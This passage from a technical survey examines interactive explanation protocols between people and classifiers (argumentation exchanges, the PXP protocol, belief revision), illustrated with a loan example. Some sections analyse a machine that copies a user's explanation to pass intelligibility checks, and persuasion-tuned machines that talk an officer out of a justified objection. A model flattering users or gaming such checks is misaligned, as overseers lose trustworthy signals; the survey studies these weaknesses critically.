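Rago and colleagues prove that everything in the shared framework connects to the claim and that no argument supports or attacks itself through a chain of others. They also say that the final stances depend only on the starting frameworks and the final shared one, not on who added what or in which order. In the last table, however, the machine's final stance varies with the score it gives to the signed copy, even though the starting and shared frameworks are the same in every row. The result therefore holds only if such scores are fixed in advance, an assumption that Rago and colleagues don't state.

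Their other properties concern whether the shared framework reflects what happened. They call an argument *pro* if some path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if some such path contains an odd number. The signed copy is pro because it attacks an attacker. If everyone uses DF-QuAD and the conflict is resolved, the shared framework contains a pro argument whenever someone's stance rose and a con argument whenever someone's fell. If the conflict remains unresolved, both kinds appear, provided both parties contributed and chose their contributions by one of two strategies described below.

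These guarantees are modest. The exchange about B satisfies them, but neither side mentioned the collateral, so the shared framework omits it. Without the collateral, the machine's strength for the claim would have been 0.4 instead of 0.6, and its stance would have stayed negative. Someone who read only the shared framework would not learn why the machine came to favour the loan.

### Simulated exchanges

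Rago and colleagues tested the method on simulated machines and humans. For each exchange, they generated 30 arguments with random relations, half of them attacks, and gave each side a framework with 15 of the arguments and random base scores. Each side also used one of four strength rules, chosen at random. They kept only pairs whose stances differed, and ran 1,000 exchanges for each combination of strategies:

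- A *shallow* party gives its strongest direct arguments about the claim, up to a set number.
- A *greedy* party adds the strongest argument that helps its side, anywhere in the shared framework.
- A *counterfactual* party works out how each possible addition would change the claim's strength by its own scores, and adds the one with the largest effect in its favour.

The table shows the main results. A "biased" human lowers the score of every new argument by 0.2, to imitate confirmation bias.

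| Machine | Human | Machine's score for new arguments | Conflicts resolved | Of these, human ended with the machine's original stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to 4 arguments | silent | none to score | 13.9% | 100% |
| Shallow, up to 4 arguments | silent, biased | none to score | 8.6% | 100% |
| Greedy | counterfactual, biased | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Greedy | counterfactual, biased | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
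| Greedy | counterfactual, biased | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | counterfactual, biased | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

The results at least partly supported all five of their hypotheses:

- Giving more arguments at once helped a shallow machine, but only up to three.
- A more biased human was harder to persuade.
- A greedy machine facing a human who argued back resolved more conflicts than a shallow one facing a silent human. Part of this came from saying more: with the greedy machine limited to three arguments, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison also changes the human's behaviour along with the machine's, so it can't isolate the effect of the machine's strategy.
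- Conflicts ended in agreement more often when the machine gave higher scores to the human's arguments, but the machine's original stance then prevailed less often.
- A counterfactual machine did better than a greedy one. It chose the most effective argument available 50.5 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent.

An example from Rago and colleagues shows why the strongest argument may not be the most effective. A machine gives a claim a strength of 0.336, while the human favours the claim. The human's strongest unused argument, with a strength of 0.6, attacks one of the machine's arguments but only cancels the support which that argument already had, so the claim rises to 0.42. A weaker argument, with a strength of 0.5, strengthens an argument for the claim and raises the claim to 0.546, which resolves the conflict.

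Real users may not choose arguments or assign scores as the simulated humans did. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) reports a human study of a different dialogue method. Some participants received a single explanation based on what the system assumed they believed, and others could question the system. Those who could ask questions did better on a comprehension test, even after minimal interaction, and those who asked several questions scored highest on both comprehension and satisfaction. This is evidence for letting users ask follow-up questions, but not for resolving disagreements by exchanging arguments with numerical strengths.

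### Disagreement about what supports what

Rago and colleagues assume that any two parties who know the same two arguments agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. They leave the effect of this assumption on exchanges with humans to future work.

A loan officer and the machine could easily disagree about whether an argument attacks or supports a claim. Suppose B has had four jobs in three years. The machine might treat this as an attack on the claim because it suggests unstable employment, while the officer treats it as support because employers keep competing to hire B. If the officer adds an arrow for support, the machine has to copy it, and the same argument then both attacks and supports the claim. The definition of a framework forbids this, so the exchange can't continue.

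A base score of zero doesn't solve the problem, because it lets a party ignore an argument but not reverse its effect. It also weakens the argument everywhere, including where the parties agree about it. The parties could instead replace "B has had four jobs" with two arguments, "B's employment is unstable" and "employers compete for B". Both sides can accept that the first attacks the claim and the second supports it, and then disagree only about the scores. But someone has to notice the double meaning first, and the protocol has no move for splitting an argument.

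### Agreement and truth

Suppose the officer's signed copy turns out to belong to another applicant. If the machine gives it a score of 0.75, the conflict resolves the same way as before, because the calculation uses only the scores and the arrows. Rago and colleagues require both parties to be truthful, but only in the sense that each adds arrows from its own framework, so a sincere mistake still meets the requirement.

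The simulations can't show whether exchanges lead to correct conclusions either, since their arguments have no content that could be true or false. The simulations resolved the most conflicts when the machine gave every new argument the maximum score. Rago and colleagues call such machines naive and warn of the dangers of credulity. Their measure of "contribution accuracy" also concerns persuasion, since it counts how often a party picked the argument that would move the other side most. A machine designed to score well on these measures might persuade an officer to drop a justified objection.

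Walton's examination dialogue could help here because it can test a source as well as a listener's understanding. Bex and Walton describe using it to look for inconsistencies in a witness's earlier answers. A lender could check the name and date on the officer's copy before scoring it, but the exchange protocol has no step for this. The exchange protocol also compares only stances, so two parties can agree about B for incompatible reasons. A protocol that tags each message can instead compare predictions and explanations separately.

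Even a correct resolution does not change the lending model. Rago and colleagues assume that an argumentation framework can represent a model, and the exchange changes only that framework. The machine's stance on B may now be positive, but *f* still rejects B until someone enters the guarantor in the file.

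## A protocol in which both sides predict, explain and revise

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues describe a protocol called PXP, short for "predict and explain", in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023; published in *Machine Learning* in 2025). The user and the machine each send a prediction with a reason for it, and each may revise its own model after reading what the other sent. The paper uses the protocol to define when the two sides understand each other, based only on the kinds of reply they send.

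### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, an early researcher in machine learning, argued in 1982 that people can follow a machine's output only if it falls within a "human window". The limits of the window come from how much the brain can store and compute. In 1988 he sorted learning systems into three classes:

- A *weak* system only has to improve its performance as it receives data.
- A *strong* system must also communicate what it has learned in a form that people can understand. Michie assumed that this form would be symbolic.
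- An *ultra-strong* system must also teach people, so that their own performance improves.

A system that can't convey what it has learned is "weak" even if it performs well. For example, a neural network could predict repayment better than any loan officer and still be weak in this sense.

Michie's classes depend on what the system communicates and to whom, so a system may represent its knowledge internally in any form. But he considered only messages from the machine to the human. Baskar and colleagues point out that symmetry suggests a "machine window" as well. The lender's model can't use an officer's correction unless she expresses it in a form the model can process.

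### Six signs of understanding

Their motivating case is a system that Khincha and colleagues built in 2020 to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks first estimate the probability of several clinical findings, and a decision tree then classifies the image from those estimates. The explanation is the path through the tree, written out as text. The system classified one image as "not Covid" because the probability of an enlarged heart was high and the probabilities of air-space opacification and three other conditions were low. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation omitted an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid.

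The radiologist disagreed with the explanation, but must have understood it to say what was missing. Baskar and colleagues turn this observation into one of six axioms, three for each direction:

| | The human's explanation is intelligible to the machine if | The machine's explanation is intelligible to the human if |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | the machine ratifies it | the human ratifies it |
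| Refutability | the machine refutes it | the human refutes it |
| Performance | it improves the machine's performance | it improves the human's performance |

Each axiom gives a sufficient condition, so an explanation may be intelligible even if none of them applies. A conclusion that an explanation is intelligible holds only for the particular human and machine involved. The axioms leave the protocol to specify what should happen next, such as whether a machine must change its model after a refutation.

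### Five functions and four replies

An agent in PXP, whether human or machine, has a *hypothesis*, which is its current model of the domain, and a record of the predictions and explanations it has received. It also needs five functions:

- PREDICT returns the hypothesis's prediction for an instance.
- EXPLAIN returns an explanation of that prediction.
- LEARN returns a hypothesis, possibly a new one, given the old one and the record.
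- MATCH decides whether two predictions are the same.
- AGREE decides whether two explanations are the same.

The protocol does not specify what these functions compute. For agents that reason with logical rules, Baskar and colleagues suggest that EXPLAIN could return the rule that produced the prediction and AGREE could test whether two rules are logically equivalent in a certain sense.

A session concerns one instance. It starts with a message tagged INIT and ends with one tagged TERM, which either side may send. Every message contains a tag, the instance, a prediction and an explanation. When an agent receives a message, it compares the contents with its own prediction and explanation, and the result determines the tag of its reply:

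| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions differ | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

In the two mixed cases, the agent adds the message to its record, runs LEARN, and computes a new prediction and explanation. If both now agree with what it received, it sends REVISE; otherwise, it sends REFUTE. A machine that accepts only part of a correction therefore has to send REFUTE, even though it has learned something.

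Suppose the machine has picked up a slightly wrong rule and approves anyone with verified income and collateral. The officer knows the correct lending rule, and both count explanations as agreeing only if they contain the same values. A session about applicant A could go like this:

1. The machine sends INIT. It predicts approval because of {*x*₁, *x*₃}.
2. The officer also predicts approval, but because of {*x*₁, *x*₂}. She sees no reason to change her rule, so she sends REFUTE with her own explanation.
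3. The machine runs LEARN and switches to the rule "verified income and long employment". Its new explanation is {*x*₁, *x*₂}, which agrees with hers, so it sends REVISE.
4. The officer now finds that both parts agree and sends RATIFY.
5. The machine sends TERM.

The machine's old rule gave the wrong decision for three of the sixteen possible applicants. The new rule is wrong only for applicant (1,0,1,1), who qualifies through collateral and a guarantor.

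PXP handles disputes about the decision itself less well. Suppose the machine has the correct rule, and the officer thinks verified income and collateral should be enough. She would approve B because of {*x*₁, *x*₃}, while the machine rejects B because of {*x*₂, *x*₄}. Both the decision and the explanation differ, so she must send REJECT, and neither side learns from the other's message before the session ends. (The party that receives TERM runs LEARN once more, so the machine may still change afterwards, but no tag records it.) If explanations are rules that name the decision they lead to, two parties who disagree about the decision can never agree on the explanation, so they would always have to send REJECT. The officer could then correct only the machine's reasons during a session, not its decisions.

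The officer also can't use PXP to report that B has a guarantor whose form the office lost. PXP lets the model change, but every message in a session is about the same instance, here (1,0,1,0), and no tag lets either side dispute its values. To correct the record, she would have to open another session about (1,0,1,1).

### One-way and two-way intelligibility

A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is *two-way intelligible* if it is one-way intelligible for both agents. The session about applicant A was two-way intelligible because the officer sent RATIFY and the machine sent REVISE.

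Baskar and colleagues try the definitions on five imaginary machines. In the table, *m* marks the machine's messages and *h* the human's.

| Machine | Tags | Intelligible for the human | Intelligible for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky: its prediction is right by chance and its explanation is gibberish | INIT*ₘ*, REFUTE*ₕ*, TERM*ₕ* | no | no |
| Obdurate: it won't or can't revise | INIT*ₘ*, REFUTE*ₕ*, REFUTE*ₘ*, …, TERM*ₕ* | no | no |
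| Compliant: it revises to agree with the human | INIT*ₘ*, REFUTE*ₕ*, REVISE*ₘ*, RATIFY*ₕ*, TERM*ₕ* | yes | yes |
| Helpful: the human revises to agree with it | INIT*ₘ*, REVISE*ₕ*, RATIFY*ₘ*, TERM*ₕ* | yes | yes |
| Incomprehensible: the human can follow neither its prediction nor its explanation | INIT*ₘ*, REJECT*ₕ*, TERM*ₕ* | no | no |

The officer who rejected the machine's reasoning about B understood it fully, but she produces the same tags as the person facing the incomprehensible machine, because REJECT means only that the prediction and the explanation both differ.

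The result can also depend on when the session stops. Suppose the machine opens and the human ratifies. If the session ends there, it is intelligible only for the human, because the machine has sent neither RATIFY nor REVISE. If the machine replies with RATIFY before the session ends, the session is two-way intelligible, even though that reply conveys nothing new.

Baskar and colleagues use these definitions to restate Michie's upper two classes. A machine is *strongly intelligible* for a human if every session between them is one-way intelligible for the human. It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if, in addition, the human sends REVISE at least once. Neither version requires symbolic explanations. Michie's ultra-strong class required people to perform better, while the new version requires only evidence that they changed their minds. This is a weaker requirement because an explanation can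 make people's decisions worse.

### Thirty X-rays and the problem of refutation

The radiologist assessed the X-ray system's predictions and explanations on 30 test images. Baskar and colleagues translated the assessments into PXP's tags afterwards:

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 RATIFY |
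| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 REFUTE |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 REFUTE, 2 REJECT |

Only the 17 ratified cases are intelligible for the radiologist under the definition, but the 11 refuted cases also qualify under the axioms, for a total of 28. Baskar and colleagues illustrate the axiom about refutation with the image from one of these 11 cases.

They deliberately exclude refutation from the definition. Suppose one agent offers a mathematical proof, and the other refutes it and ends the session. The second agent may have found a faulty step or may have been unable to follow the proof, and the tag is the same in both cases. This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on tags alone. In the X-ray study, though, the radiologist had also written down what was wrong.

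Under the exclusion, whether the human is judged to understand also depends on what the machine does later. The X-ray system could not revise its model in response to the radiologist. If it had added the missing opacification to its explanation, the radiologist could have ratified the new version, and the session would have counted as intelligible for the radiologist, even though her grasp of the first explanation would have been the same. A machine that doesn't revise can therefore make an expert appear to understand nothing. One could avoid this by counting a refutation as evidence of understanding if it identifies a particular part of the explanation and gives a replacement, but the tag alone doesn't show whether it does.

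The translation into tags doesn't quite follow the protocol's own rule either. All five incomplete explanations became REFUTE, including one with a correct prediction and three with wrong ones, and no single choice of AGREE produces that result. If an incomplete explanation counts as disagreeing, the three with wrong predictions should be REJECT. If it counts as agreeing, the one with a correct prediction should be RATIFY, and the number of intelligible cases rises to 18. The main finding hardly changes, but the split between refutations and rejections depends on a judgement that the protocol was supposed to settle.

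On either reading, the X-ray system is not strongly intelligible to this radiologist, even though a decision tree produced its explanations. Baskar and colleagues take such results to show that people don't necessarily understand logical explanations.

### Other systems described in PXP's terms

The protocol can also describe how a machine responds to a human's explanation. In Dash and colleagues' work on drug design, human experts supplied chemical knowledge, such as which ring structures a molecule contains, as logical statements. Adding these statements improved the predictions of an ordinary neural network on 71 of 73 datasets and those of a graph neural network on 63. Baskar and colleagues treat each improvement as a REVISE from the machine and every other result as a REFUTE. On this interpretation, the human's knowledge was intelligible to each network on the datasets where its predictions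 improved, but Dash and colleagues reported that chemists could not understand either network.

This is a good example of one-way intelligibility, but it applies the tag rule loosely. A machine should send REVISE when its new explanation agrees with the human's, and nobody compared explanations in these experiments. Better predictions show that the networks used the statements, but not that they came to predict for the reasons the chemists gave.

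The longest-running example is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that interpreted chemical pathology reports. It presented each interpretation and the rules behind it to a pathologist, who either accepted both or corrected them. The system then had to change its rules to fit any correction. It began with about 200 rules and reached 950 in about 120 working days, although the pathologist had no programming experience. By then, it handled around 500 reports a day, and about 92 per cent of its interpretations were correct for the right reasons. Accepted interpretations correspond to sessions that are intelligible for the human, and corrected ones to two-way intelligible sessions. PEIRS is better evidence than the X-ray study that such exchanges are practical, since corrections built most of the model. It is weaker evidence of two-way learning, because only the machine ever revised.

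PXP can also represent most conversations under the protocol that Madumal and colleagues derived from transcripts, except those in which the explainer answers a question with a question. An agent can open a session by sending an instance with question marks in place of the prediction or the explanation. A rule overrides the tag table and tags any answer to such a message REFUTE, whatever the answer contains. If the officer asks what the lender decided about B and why, the machine's cooperative answer therefore counts as a refutation.

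### Why a session may never end

The basic protocol allows two agents to reply to each other forever. An officer might refute the machine's explanation and then every revision it sends. Baskar and colleagues rule out this kind of cycle by assuming that the agents are *compatible*. Two agents are compatible in a session if their MATCH functions always give the same answer about each other's predictions, and their AGREE functions always give the same answer about each other's explanations. Compatible agents can still disagree about a prediction or an explanation, as long as both recognize the disagreement.

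Compatibility greatly simplifies sessions. An agent sends REVISE only if, by its own test, its new prediction and explanation agree with what the other side last sent. The other side hasn't changed its hypothesis since then, and its test gives the same answer, so it must send RATIFY or end the session with TERM. By similar reasoning, only RATIFY or TERM can follow RATIFY, and only REJECT or TERM can follow REJECT.

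Agents can still repeat themselves. Suppose the machine and the officer both have the correct lending rule, but the machine explains A's approval with {*x*₁, *x*₂} and the officer explains it with {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄}, both correctly. If AGREE requires identical sets and LEARN leaves the rule alone, each will refute the other forever, and neither will count as understanding the other, even though their models are the same. A looser AGREE could accept any set that forces the prediction. But each agent would have to check this against its own model, and agents with different models could reach different answers, which would make the agents incompatible.

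The modified protocol PXP(*k*) allows each kind of repetition at most *k* times. The four kinds are repeated RATIFY, repeated REJECT, and two forms of repeated REFUTE, one for each mixed case in the tag table. The longest possible session has an INIT, a first REFUTE, 2*k* further refutations, a REVISE, a RATIFY, *k* further ratifications and a TERM. That makes 3*k* + 5 messages, or eight if *k* = 1. The limit ends the exchange without resolving any disagreement, so the machine and the officer in the example above would stop refuting each other but still disagree.

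Even a few messages can also require a lot of computation. In the mixed cases, an agent has to run PREDICT and EXPLAIN, then LEARN, then PREDICT and EXPLAIN again. If EXPLAIN computes an abductive explanation of a neural network's prediction, each call may be as hard as the verification problems described earlier, and LEARN may involve retraining the network.

The guarantee that sessions end applies only to compatible agents, and several of the paper's examples don't meet that condition. Between compatible agents, REFUTE can't follow REVISE, but Baskar and colleagues describe longer sessions with the lucky and compliant machines in which the human refutes a revision and the machine revises again. The same sequence appears in two logged sessions from ACUITY, a program that helps security experts detect cyber-attacks by building logical rules from examples. In each, an expert entered an incident,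 the machine constructed a rule for it (REVISE in PXP's terms), the expert objected to the rule (REFUTE), and the machine produced another.

This happens because people often notice what is wrong with a rule only when they see it written down. The expert's first message therefore did not contain everything she would later require. Real users are likely to be incompatible with the machine in exactly the sessions where they are thinking hard. Baskar and colleagues mention that agents could establish common ground in an exchange before the session, but they don't specify one, and it couldn't cover objections that the expert hasn't yet thought of.

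### What the correctness result assumes

Baskar and colleagues prove that their definition fits the axioms in one direction. If a session is one-way intelligible for the human, then either she has ratified an explanation from the machine or such an explanation has improved her performance. The corresponding statement holds for the machine. (The 11 refuted X-ray explanations show that the converse fails, since an axiom can apply when the definition doesn't.)

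The proof depends on two assumptions for each agent, called *actuation constraints*. The first is that an agent ratifies an explanation whenever the predictions match and the explanations agree, which adds little to the tag rule. The proof relies mainly on the second, which is that an agent's performance improves whenever it moves from disagreement to full agreement with the other side.

This is true only if the other side was right. If we swap the two parties' rules in the session about applicant A, the machine starts with the correct lending rule and explains the approval by {*x*₁, *x*₂}. The officer wrongly believes that the decision depends on verified income and collateral, so she refutes the explanation and offers {*x*₁, *x*₃}. The machine adopts her rule and sends REVISE, and she ratifies. The tags are the same as before and the session is again two-way intelligible, but the machine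 has gone from no wrong decisions to three.

An *oracle*, a source of labels that are always right, can protect a session against shared errors. Every agent must keep its predictions consistent with any label it has received from the oracle. If a session between compatible agents ends in consensus and either party has the oracle's label for the instance, both parties' predictions match that label. Only one party therefore needs to consult the oracle, which saves money if labels are expensive.

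The result requires MATCH to be transitive, but it may not be when predictions are numbers. Suppose two credit scores match if they differ by at most 5. If the oracle's score is 600, the machine's is 604 and the officer's is 608, the machine matches both of the others, but the officer doesn't match the oracle. The oracle also supplies labels without reasons, so the two parties may agree on the right decision for the wrong reason. A lender's closest equivalent to an oracle is the borrower's repayment record, which isn't available until years after the session.

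### A machine that revises to please the user

A machine doesn't even need to learn a rule to pass. Suppose that its LEARN function stores the officer's latest message about an applicant, and that PREDICT and EXPLAIN return that message whenever someone asks about the same applicant again. Whenever a session reaches one of the mixed cases, the machine's new prediction and explanation are copies of hers, so it can truthfully send REVISE. A compatible officer who replies has to ratify her own words, and the session is two-way intelligible. The same machine would do equally well with an officer who believed the opposite.

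Baskar and colleagues describe the compliant machine as a human teaching a machine. The tags can't distinguish teaching from flattery, because a session covers one instance, but an explanation also applies to others. If the officer's {*x*₁, *x*₃} explains A's approval, everyone with verified income and collateral should be approved, including B. A second session about B would therefore expose a machine that had copied the officer's explanation without adopting the rule. PXP permits such a session, and its messages can cover several instances, but the definition of intelligibility doesn't require such a test.

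The same doubt applies to the human. An agent that follows the protocol sends RATIFY only after working out its own prediction and explanation and comparing them with the ones it received, so the message is much stronger evidence than simple assent. But an officer at a screen can press a "ratify" button without doing either, and the log will look the same.

### Free text and language models

A program can decide whether two explanations agree if they are written as logical rules, but this is harder with free text. The machine might write that B has "a short employment history and no one to guarantee the loan", and the officer that B "hasn't been in the job long enough and nobody has signed for him". These agree in meaning but share few words. If the officer had mentioned only the job, someone would have to decide whether an explanation that covers half of another agrees with it. Baskar and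 colleagues expect that AGREE for natural language may have to be a model built from data. Errors in that model would then lead to wrong tags. For example, a model that is too lenient would tag refutations as ratifications.

Mestha and colleagues (2024) nevertheless applied PXP to conversations with a large language model. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* presents the approach as a more structured alternative to ordinary prompting when experts analyse data with such a model. The language model generates predictions and explanations, and a human expert or a stand-in for one, such as a database, tests them.

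*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a system in which the two agents communicate only through a central procedure called INTERACT, which calls on them in turn. Each agent's message goes into a shared relational database, and INTERACT reads it and passes it to the other agent as context for the next reply. Because the database holds every message, sessions are easy to inspect afterwards.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) reports that tests in radiology and drug discovery verified the protocol's effectiveness, but notes that PXP was not designed for agents based on language models. One difference is that a language model can change its answer in response to the expert's message without changing its weights, so a revision may last no longer than the conversation. The model can also easily repeat the expert's preferred explanation, because it is in the text the model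 is responding to. Counting REVISE tags would therefore not show whether the model had understood the explanation or only repeated it, unless the expert also asked about a case where the explanation makes a difference.

Using a database in place of the expert creates another difficulty, because the session counts as intelligible for the human side when the database "ratifies" an explanation that no human has read. The database can confirm that a predicted label matches its entry, and with a suitable AGREE function it can compare explanations with stored ones. Many sessions can therefore be run without taking up an expert's time.

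## User corrections as changes to a set of rules

PXP gives every agent a LEARN function but does not specify how it should change the agent's hypothesis. Suppose the loan officer tells the lender, "We should approve anyone with verified income and collateral." Her rule covers four of the sixteen possible applicants. The lender already approves three of them and rejects the fourth, applicant B. It could adopt her rule and approve B, keep its own rules and reject B, or accept her rule for everyone except B. *Belief change theory* deals with such choices.

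### Belief change and its postulates

The theory starts with a stock of beliefs and a new piece of information that may contradict them. An *operator* takes both and returns a new stock. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose 1985 paper is the usual starting point, listed *postulates*, conditions that any reasonable operator should meet. Three ideas recur in such lists:

- *Success*: the new stock includes the new information.
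- *Consistency*: the new stock doesn't contradict itself.
- *Minimal change*: the operator gives up old beliefs only where it has to.

The postulates usually leave some choices open. Suppose the officer has checked B's income and collateral, and believes that B has a guarantor and that the lender approves anyone with verified income, collateral and a guarantor. If she learns that the lender rejected B, she must give up one of these two beliefs, but the postulates don't determine which. Researchers also dispute some of the postulates, as *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) notes.

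The theory distinguishes *revision*, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged situation, from *update*, which adjusts beliefs when the situation changes. The lender needs to revise its beliefs if the office lost the form from B's guarantor, but update them if the guarantor signed only yesterday.

### A knowledge base of decisions and explanations

Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply revision to feedback about classifiers. They write everything as rules of the form "condition ⇒ classes". The condition can combine feature values with "and", "or" and "not", and every instance that meets it should get one of the listed classes. An *explanation knowledge base* contains two kinds of rule:

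- The *data* are rules about single instances, one for each instance whose classification is known.
- The *explanations* are general rules that some explanation method has extracted from the classifier. They are tentative, because such methods can be imprecise.

For the lender, let the data contain all sixteen decisions, and let the explanations be three of the abductive explanations found earlier, written as rules:

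- verified income and long employment ⇒ approve
- verified income, collateral and a guarantor ⇒ approve
- no long employment and no guarantor ⇒ reject

The user's feedback is one more rule, here "verified income and collateral ⇒ approve". Three definitions describe how it relates to the rest.

One set of rules *enforces* another if, whenever a rule in the second set covers an instance, some rule in the first set also covers it and allows only classes that the second set's rule allows. The first explanation above enforces the data rule that approves applicant A. The data together enforce the first explanation because they approve all four applicants it covers.

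A set of rules is *consistent* if any two rules that cover the same instance share at least one class. The officer's rule is inconsistent with two rules in the base that cover B and end in "reject", one a data rule and the other an explanation.

A rule is *τ-coherent* with a classifier, for a threshold τ between 0 and 1, if the classifier agrees with the rule on at least a fraction τ of the known instances the rule covers. The officer's rule covers (1,0,1,0), (1,0,1,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). The lender approves all but the first, so the rule is 0.75-coherent. The same probability, 0.75, made {*x*₁, *x*₃} a δ-sufficient reason for A's approval at δ = 0.7. The three explanations have no exceptions, so they are 1-coherent, or simply *coherent*.

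The share depends on which decisions are on record. If the lender had never assessed an applicant like B, the officer's rule would be fully coherent, because a rule that covers nobody on record is automatically coherent.

Rago and Martinez also state a theorem that would let a program check feedback without running the model. If the data match the classifier's known decisions exactly, a set of rules is coherent with the classifier if and only if adding it to the data creates no inconsistency. This holds for the lender, whose data cover every possible applicant, but it can fail when the data have gaps. For example, without B's record, the officer's rule and the explanation ending in "reject" are both coherent, yet they contradict each other about B. The proof assumes that the added rules are consistent with each other, but the theorem doesn't require this.

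### Resolving the conflict about applicant B

Rago and Martinez describe three settings, which differ in how far the system trusts its users. The table applies them to the officer's rule.

| Setting | Priority | Officer's rule | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer is debugging the model | the feedback | accepted whole | the data now approve B, and the explanation ending in "reject" no longer covers applicants with verified income and collateral |
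| A small group evaluates the model before release | neither | narrowed to applicants who also have long employment or a guarantor | unchanged |
| Many people use the deployed model | the existing rules | narrowed in the same way, or rejected | unchanged |

After the developer's correction, the base describes a lender that approves on *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ *x*₃), which means six applicants instead of five.

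The evaluators and the deployed system reach the same result here because the table assumes that the evaluators protect the data. Rago and Martinez suggest doing this if, for example, someone has curated the data to be unbiased. If B's decision weren't on record, the officer's rule would conflict only with a tentative explanation. The evaluators could then accept her rule in full and narrow the explanation, but the deployed system would still keep the explanation and narrow her rule.

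Narrowing the rule does not help the officer in this case, because her objection was about B and the three applicants that the narrowed rule covers are already approved in the data. Rago and Martinez also warn that accepting part of a rule can introduce bias. For example, the system might apply a correction only to an ethnic minority when the user meant it for everyone.

With a lower threshold of τ = 0.75, the lender could instead store the officer's whole rule among the explanations and still keep B's rejection in the data. Anyone who consulted this base about B would find one rule for approval and two for rejection. Rago and Martinez allow for this in principle, since they accept that some applications may need only the data to be consistent, but they assume τ = 1 for most of the paper and leave lower thresholds to future work.

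### Which postulates suit which setting

The postulates that Rago and Martinez examine come from work on revising finite sets of statements. Their assessment is as follows.

| Postulate | Requirement | Developer | Evaluators | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The new base enforces the feedback | suitable | only weaker versions | only weaker versions |
| Inclusion | The new base contains only old rules and the feedback | needs a new version | needs a new version | only a weaker version |
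| Consistency | The new base is consistent | only if the old base was | only if the old base was | only if the old base was |
| Relevance | An old rule goes only if it contributes to a conflict | suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Uniformity | Feedback that conflicts with the same old rules leaves the same old rules in place | suitable | suitable | suitable |

Success has several weaker versions. *Relative success* requires the system to either accept all of the feedback or leave the base unchanged. *Weak success* requires it to accept feedback that does not conflict with the base. *Proxy success* requires it to accept some rule that follows from the feedback, with the same result as if the user had submitted only that rule. *Weak proxy success* does not require the accepted rule to follow from the feedback.

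Rago and Martinez suggest these last two as ways to ensure that every evaluator's feedback plays a part, but they are too weak to ensure this. On the lending data, a system that ignores all feedback satisfies proxy success, because the base already enforces the narrowed version of the officer's rule. Submitting either version leaves the base unchanged, so the two results are the same.

Inclusion causes the opposite problem because it forbids rewriting rules. A narrowed explanation is neither an old rule nor the feedback, so the system would have to delete the explanation. For the developer, Rago and Martinez propose a version that also permits any rule the old base enforces. This allows the narrowed explanation, but not a new data rule that approves B, because the old base rejects B. The system would have to delete B's data rule and apply the officer's general rule instead. Yet Rago and Martinez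 elsewhere describe updating a conflicting data rule as desirable in this setting.

Relevance protects rules unrelated to the dispute, such as "verified income and long employment ⇒ approve". Its exact definition also forbids rewriting rules, so Rago and Martinez mention a weaker condition, *core-retainment*, that permits it.

Suppose one officer submits the general rule and another submits only "approve B". Both submissions conflict with the same two rules, B's data rule and the explanation ending in "reject". Uniformity therefore requires keeping the same old rules in both cases, even though the first officer made a claim about four applicants and the second about one.

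Rago and Martinez name existing operators that could serve as starting points, such as *screened revision*, which protects a chosen part of the base, and *selective revision*, which can accept part of the feedback. They have not yet constructed an operator for any of the settings or tested one on users. Their analysis treats each piece of feedback as a single rule, independent of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover two evaluators who contradict each other.

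They give no complexity results either, but the difficulty of checking consistency follows from the definition. Two rules conflict if they have no class in common and some instance meets both conditions. When each condition is a list of feature values, as in an abductive explanation, a program can check whether such an instance exists by comparing the lists. When conditions can be arbitrary formulas, finding such an instance is the SAT problem.

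### Rectifying a classifier

In *On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings*, Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2021) assume that a classifier has already been encoded as a Boolean circuit that gives the same outputs and can therefore make decisions itself. They modify this circuit to comply with background knowledge *T*, which they consider more reliable than the classifier because the classifier's training data may have been noisy.

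Ordinary revision fails at this task because one of its standard postulates requires the operator to join old and new information with "and" whenever the two are consistent. Suppose the old information is "the lender approves exactly when *f* = 1" and the new information is the officer's rule, *T*. The two are consistent, since fifteen applicants satisfy both with their present decisions. But the old information requires the lender to reject B, while *T* requires it to approve B, so joining them implies that no applicant like B exists.

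*Rectification* avoids this by requiring the result to be a classifier, with exactly one output for every instance. The other main postulates keep an instance's classification if it already fits what *T* implies about that instance, and otherwise change it to what *T* implies. If *T* contradicts itself on every instance, the classifier stays the same.

For classifiers with a yes-or-no output, Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, prove that only one operator satisfies the postulates. It can be described as a test on each applicant:

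1. Check whether *T* permits approval and whether *T* permits rejection.
2. If *T* permits only one of the two, give that decision.
3. If *T* permits both or neither, keep the old decision.

The officer's rule requires approval for B and changes no other decision, so the rectified lender approves on *x*₁ ∧ (*x*₂ ∨ *x*₃), as in the developer's setting. A circuit for this test consists of the old circuit, two copies of *T* and a few extra gates, so a program can build it in linear time.

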